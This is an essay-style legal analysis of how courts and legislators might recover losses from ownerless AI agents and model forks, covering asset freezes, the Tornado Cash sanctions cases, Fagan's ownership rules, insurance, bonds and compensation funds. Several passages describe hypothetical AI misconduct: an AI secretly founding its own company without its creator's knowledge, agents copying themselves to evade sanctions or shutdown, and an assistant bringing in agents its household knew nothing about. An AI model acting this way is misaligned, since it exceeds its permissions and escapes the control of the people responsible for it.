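A default judgment can give a regulator a court order to shut down a service, as well as money. The order to shut down Ooki DAO's website also covered any company that provided its web hosting or domain registration, according to a statement by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2023). But Ooki's trading system ran on the Ethereum blockchain, as Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains, so removing the website made the system harder to use but did not delete it.

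### Freezing the money first

Somebody could empty the company's account before the court gives judgment. US federal courts generally can't prevent this in an ordinary claim for damages. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just because the claimant might win later. California law, however, lets claimants attach a defendant's property before trial if they have a business contract claim for a fixed or easily calculated sum. The claimant must normally provide a $10,000 guarantee against wrongful attachment, even when only $3,000 is at stake.

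English courts can freeze assets even when the claimant can't name the defendant. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2017), fraudsters had broken into a company's email and sent its bank false payment instructions. The court froze the fraudsters' assets worldwide, and the banks that held the money had to comply once they knew about the order.

Crypto exchanges can also freeze accounts, and the companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze coins in any wallet. In 2022 a New York judge ordered a freeze on about $1.3 million in stablecoins after hackers stole from LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein. LCX's lawyers delivered the court papers by sending a digital token to the hackers' wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze coins, so a court can't seize bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet without the private key.

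### Suing the property itself

When a ship causes harm far from its owners, a court can arrest it and hear a claim against the ship itself, as Leibo and colleagues describe. If the owners don't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship to satisfy the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an ownerless AI agent the same way, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. Seizing the money would work better. An arrested ship has to stay in port, but arresting one copy of a fork doesn't stop anyone from starting another.

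US law already allows something similar for web addresses. Since 1999, a trademark owner who can't find the person behind an infringing address has been able to sue the address itself. The court can cancel or transfer the address but can't award damages. Governments can also sue property connected with a crime, and victims can ask for a share of what the government recovers. Neither lawsuit would help the bookkeeping customer, who has no trademark and lost money through a mistake rather than a crime.

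### Dissolving the company or cutting off its suppliers

A company with nobody in charge will probably miss a fee or lose its registered agent eventually. Under the model LLC law, the state can then dissolve the company if it doesn't fix the problem within 60 days of being notified. Dissolving the company doesn't pay anybody, and the software may keep running.

The customer could instead ask a court to appoint a receiver to take over the company's bank account, passwords and server. A receiver could close the service and sell anything of value, but would probably charge more than the $3,000 in the account.

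Stopping a service through its suppliers is usually quicker. A private customer may struggle to get a court order against a supplier, because courts prefer to award damages when money would make up for the loss. But the customer can complain to the web host, whose terms probably allow it to suspend a harmful service. A customer who paid by card can also dispute recent charges, which might recover a few $100 fees but none of the $40,000.

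If nobody is running the fork, nobody will move it to a new host. The exception would be an agent that can copy itself to other servers, like those at the higher levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe.

### Tornado Cash and software nobody can own

Software is harder to seize if it isn't anyone's property. US courts considered this problem in litigation over Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer whose developers gave up the power to change its main programs.

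Users of Tornado Cash deposit coins in a shared pool from one address and withdraw them to another, which hides the connection between the two. Smart contracts run the pools. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, prohibiting Americans from using it. The Treasury alleged that people had laundered over $7 billion through it, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, arguing among other things that the law allowed the government to block only "property", and that the smart contracts were not property.

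A Texas judge sided with the Treasury, reasoning that the DAO running Tornado Cash had an interest in the smart contracts because they earned it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The judge also compared the smart contracts to vending machines, which can make a contract with a customer when no human is present.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed this decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that nobody could own the contracts, because nobody could change them, delete them or stop others from using them. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure to permanently remove the option of controlling the code, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by the writer Molly White. The court rejected the comparison with a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A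 Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. It also noted that the contracts had kept working despite the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). In April the Texas judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). A Florida judge had earlier decided a similar case in the Treasury's favour. Both sides agreed to end that case in July 2025, and the appeals court erased the Florida ruling without deciding who was right (The Block, *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to*, 2025).

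Tornado Cash still works. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that the hacker began moving tens of millions of dollars through it in November 2026.

The government could still pursue the people who built it. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that prosecutors can charge someone with conspiracy without proving that the contracts are property. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

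*Van Loon* interprets one sanctions law and expressly concerns smart contracts that nobody can change. It leaves open how the law applies to contracts that somebody can change, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns developers that making a contract upgradeable may expose it to sanctions.

Most forks are more like the vending machine than Tornado Cash. A language model is far too large to run inside an Ethereum smart contract, so it needs a server, and whoever controls the server can change the model or turn it off. An agent could still keep its earnings in a contract that nobody can alter, in which case a court could stop the agent but might be unable to seize its money.

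### Fagan's rules for assigning an owner

Fagan, a law professor, wants every autonomous AI to have an owner who can pay its taxes and answer for its harms. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, he argues that property law already has suitable rules.

Fagan would apply accession to an AI that is traceable to its creator. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely attached to. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the savings.

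Fagan imagines a company called Parent, Inc., whose AI searches for gaps between existing patents. Parent tells the AI to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan acknowledges that the law would have to change before an AI could do this, because corporations need human directors.

Traditional accession rules don't fit Orphan exactly. A calf depends on its mother and a crop on its soil, but an AI can run independently and far from its creator. Fagan thinks the best comparison is with mixed goods, which belong to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Orphan did the work, but only because Parent had created the AI, so he would give the business to Parent. He adds that Parent would invest less in useful AI if it could not keep what the AI produced.

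Fagan writes that an AI can become untraceable when its owner loses it, another AI creates it without leaving a record, or someone deliberately hides its connection to its owner. If the AI is on a private server, he would still apply accession and give ownership of it to the person or company using the server.

If the AI is on a cloud service, Fagan would usually give it to the first person to take control of it, just as a wild animal usually belongs to whoever catches it. He wouldn't give it to the cloud company, because a company like Amazon would have done nothing to attract the AI and would have no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Getting past the AI's encryption would count as taking control, because a court could easily verify it. A specialist might break the encryption and then sell the AI to someone who could use it. US law currently bans breaking into other people's accounts,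 but Fagan notes that legislators could change it to allow this kind of capture.

Sometimes capturing an AI would cost more than the AI is worth. Suppose taking over the bookkeeping service would cost $5,000 in expert time and the new owner could sell it for $3,000. Nobody would do it without a bounty of at least $2,000. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay such bounties, including for AIs that commit crimes, if the benefits exceed the cost of paying and administering them. A government agency could also try to capture the AI, and nobody would collect the bounty if it succeeded.

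Fagan opposes making the government the automatic owner of every untraceable AI, because the government would control nothing until someone captured the AI and, without competitors, would have less reason to hurry. This is a fair point about software in hiding, but it is less persuasive for money and companies, where a claimant at least knows which office to contact. In England, the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown, and a creditor usually has six years to ask a court to revive the company in order to make a claim.

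### Renouncing ownership to avoid tax

Fagan's concern about tax comes from Cowen's suggestion that people might renounce ownership of an AI and keep using it. Fagan adds that untaxed AIs could drive taxed ones out of business. Suppose two identical bookkeeping services each have nine customers and costs of $650 a month. The owned service charges each customer $100 a month, earns $250 and pays 25 per cent tax, which leaves $187.50. An ownerless service that paid no tax could charge about $93 and make the same profit. Customers who cared only about price would choose the ownerless service, and more people would have a reason to give up ownership.

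Renouncing an AI to avoid tax would be less attractive than it seems. Owners who use an AI for their own chores don't owe tax on the value of that work, just as they don't owe tax on the work of their vacuum cleaner. Tax matters only when other people pay the AI. An owner who then gave up $250 in earnings would avoid only $62.50 in tax. If the owner pretended to give up the earnings but still decided where they went, the owner would probably still owe the tax, because US courts look at who controls income as well as whose name is on it.

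The main danger is that an AI that appears ownerless has a hidden owner. Fagan also recognises this, describing a creator who programs a supposedly ownerless AI to collect payments and secretly pass them on. Assigning the AI a new owner would stop this only if the new owner also found and cut off the secret payments.

### Applying Fagan's rules to forks

Parent, Inc. created its AI, but a fork may have a base developer, a modifier and an operator. A court that applied the rule for mixed goods and compared the value of their inputs might give the base developer every fork of its model, because the developer probably spent far more on training the model than anyone spent on fine-tuning it. That would make little sense after the developer had given everyone permission to use the weights. The operator is a better choice, because the operator started the service and chose what it would do.

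First possession also works differently for things that people can copy. Once a hunter catches an elk, nobody else can catch it. Someone who captures the bookkeeping fork gets one running copy, along with its passwords, customers and money, but the weights stay on the model-sharing site, and anybody can use them to start a rival service the same day. Capturing a criminal fork would also stop only one copy, so the bounty would have to reward people for each copy they stopped. Since starting another copy costs very little, some people might create copies themselves to claim the reward.

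A new owner might not have to compensate people for earlier harm. In US law, someone who buys a business's assets usually doesn't take on its debts, with exceptions for fraud and for buyers that merely continue the old company. A person who captured an AI wouldn't even have bought it. If the captor of the bookkeeping service could keep the $3,000 and owe nothing for the earlier harm, the injured customer would be worse off than if nobody had captured it.

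Making captors liable for earlier harm would create the opposite problem. A service with $3,000 in cash and a resale value of $3,000 is worth $6,000, so nobody would take on its $40,000 debt without a bounty of at least $34,000. Whoever funded the bounty would in effect be compensating the customer. A better rule might treat the AI like a dead person's estate, where creditors get paid before the heirs. The captor would keep only what was left but would never owe more than the captured property was worth.

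It would also be hard to decide when an AI's operator is really untraceable. The operator may have kept their name private for good reasons, or be in hospital. A first-possession rule could let a burglar claim that the operator had seemed impossible to find. Some lost-property laws deal with this by requiring finders to report valuable finds and wait for the owner. A similar rule for AI would be fairer to absent owners, but would lose some of the speed that Fagan values.

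The private-server rule could be unfair too. In Arbel and colleagues' story, a household's AI assistant brought in agents the family knew nothing about. If those agents had been running on the family's computer, Fagan's rule might make the family their owners. That would be reasonable if the family only had to turn the computer off, but making them pay for what the agents had already done would be much harder to justify.

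None of these rules would apply to the bookkeeping service while its LLC exists, because the LLC owns the service even if nobody can find the LLC's owner. They would matter more for a fork that somebody abandoned without forming a company.

### Securing payment in advance

All the remedies so far depend on what is left after the harm. Legislators could instead require an operator to set money aside before starting operations. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could let a slave use for trading. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Under a "digital peculium", an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the harm it might cause, much as an AIC would need capital under Delaware's draft bill.

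**Insurance** can cover losses much larger than the business itself. The bookkeeping service's errors would cost an insurer $250 a month on average, the same as they would cost a figurehead. Adding $75 for the insurer's expenses brings the premium to $325, which is $75 more than the service's surplus. To break even, the service would have to charge each of its nine customers about $8 more a month. If it couldn't, it would close, which may be the right result if it had stayed in business only because its customers bore the cost of its mistakes.

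The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, with liability limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The proposal never became law, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would only have required a review, after five years, of whether insurance was needed.

**A bond** is a promise by a bank or bonding company to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the business doesn't. California requires a $25,000 bond from building contractors and a $5,000 bond from many paid tax preparers. With a $25,000 bond, the bookkeeping customer could recover $28,000 in total if nobody else had claimed on it. The bonding company pays even if the operator has disappeared. It expects the operator to repay it, so it would want to check who the operator is, as an insurer would.

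Leibo and colleagues also discuss proposals for each agent to put up a stake that it loses if it breaks the rules. They point out that an agent under sanctions could copy itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest owner closes a company and opens another. The stake discourages this only if each new identity costs more than the agent can gain by abandoning the old one.

**A compensation fund** could cover harm by operators who had no insurance or bond. The UK has a similar system for motor accidents. Drivers must have insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Insurers fund the Bureau and pass the cost on to insured drivers through their premiums. In the same way, insured AI operators could pay for harm caused by unknown ones.

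Suppose there were 100,000 paid AI services, and 1 per cent of them each caused a $40,000 loss every year that nobody else would cover. The fund would need $40 million a year. If every service contributed, each would pay $400. If half stayed out, the others would each have to pay $800, and some might then leave too.

Charging someone other than the operators would avoid this problem but create others. A levy on cloud companies would be easy to collect but would miss operators who run forks at home. A levy on base developers would reach companies that profit from AI, but a university that released a model for free would have no sales to pay it from. Taxpayers could pay instead, which would protect victims but give operators no reason to be careful. A levy on both insured operators and cloud companies seems the most practical, as long as the fund can recover its money from any operator it later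 identifies.

The fund would also need to guard against false claims, since someone could invent a loss and blame an AI that no longer exists. The Motor Insurers' Bureau generally doesn't pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle unless someone was also seriously injured. An AI fund with a similar rule wouldn't cover losses from a bookkeeping error.

### What the bookkeeping customer can recover

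Nobody has required the bookkeeping service to have insurance or a bond, so the customer can claim only from the LLC. Assume its terms of service don't validly limit its liability. The lawyer gets a default judgment for $40,000, then has an officer order the bank to hand over the company's money. The customer recovers at most $3,000, before court fees and the lawyer's bill, and the LLC still owes $37,000.

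The service's surplus of $250 a month, or $3,000 a year, would not cover the interest on what the customer is still owed. A California judgment against a company normally earns 10 per cent simple interest a year, which is $3,700 on this debt. Even if the customer received the whole surplus, the debt would grow by $700 in the first year.

The customer could ask a court to redirect all $900 of the monthly revenue, but the service could not then pay its suppliers and would soon stop. Closing the service is better than leaving it running, which would put other customers at risk of the same error with no money in the account to compensate them. The lawyer should collect the $3,000 before asking the web host to suspend the service, because the other customers may want refunds from the same account.
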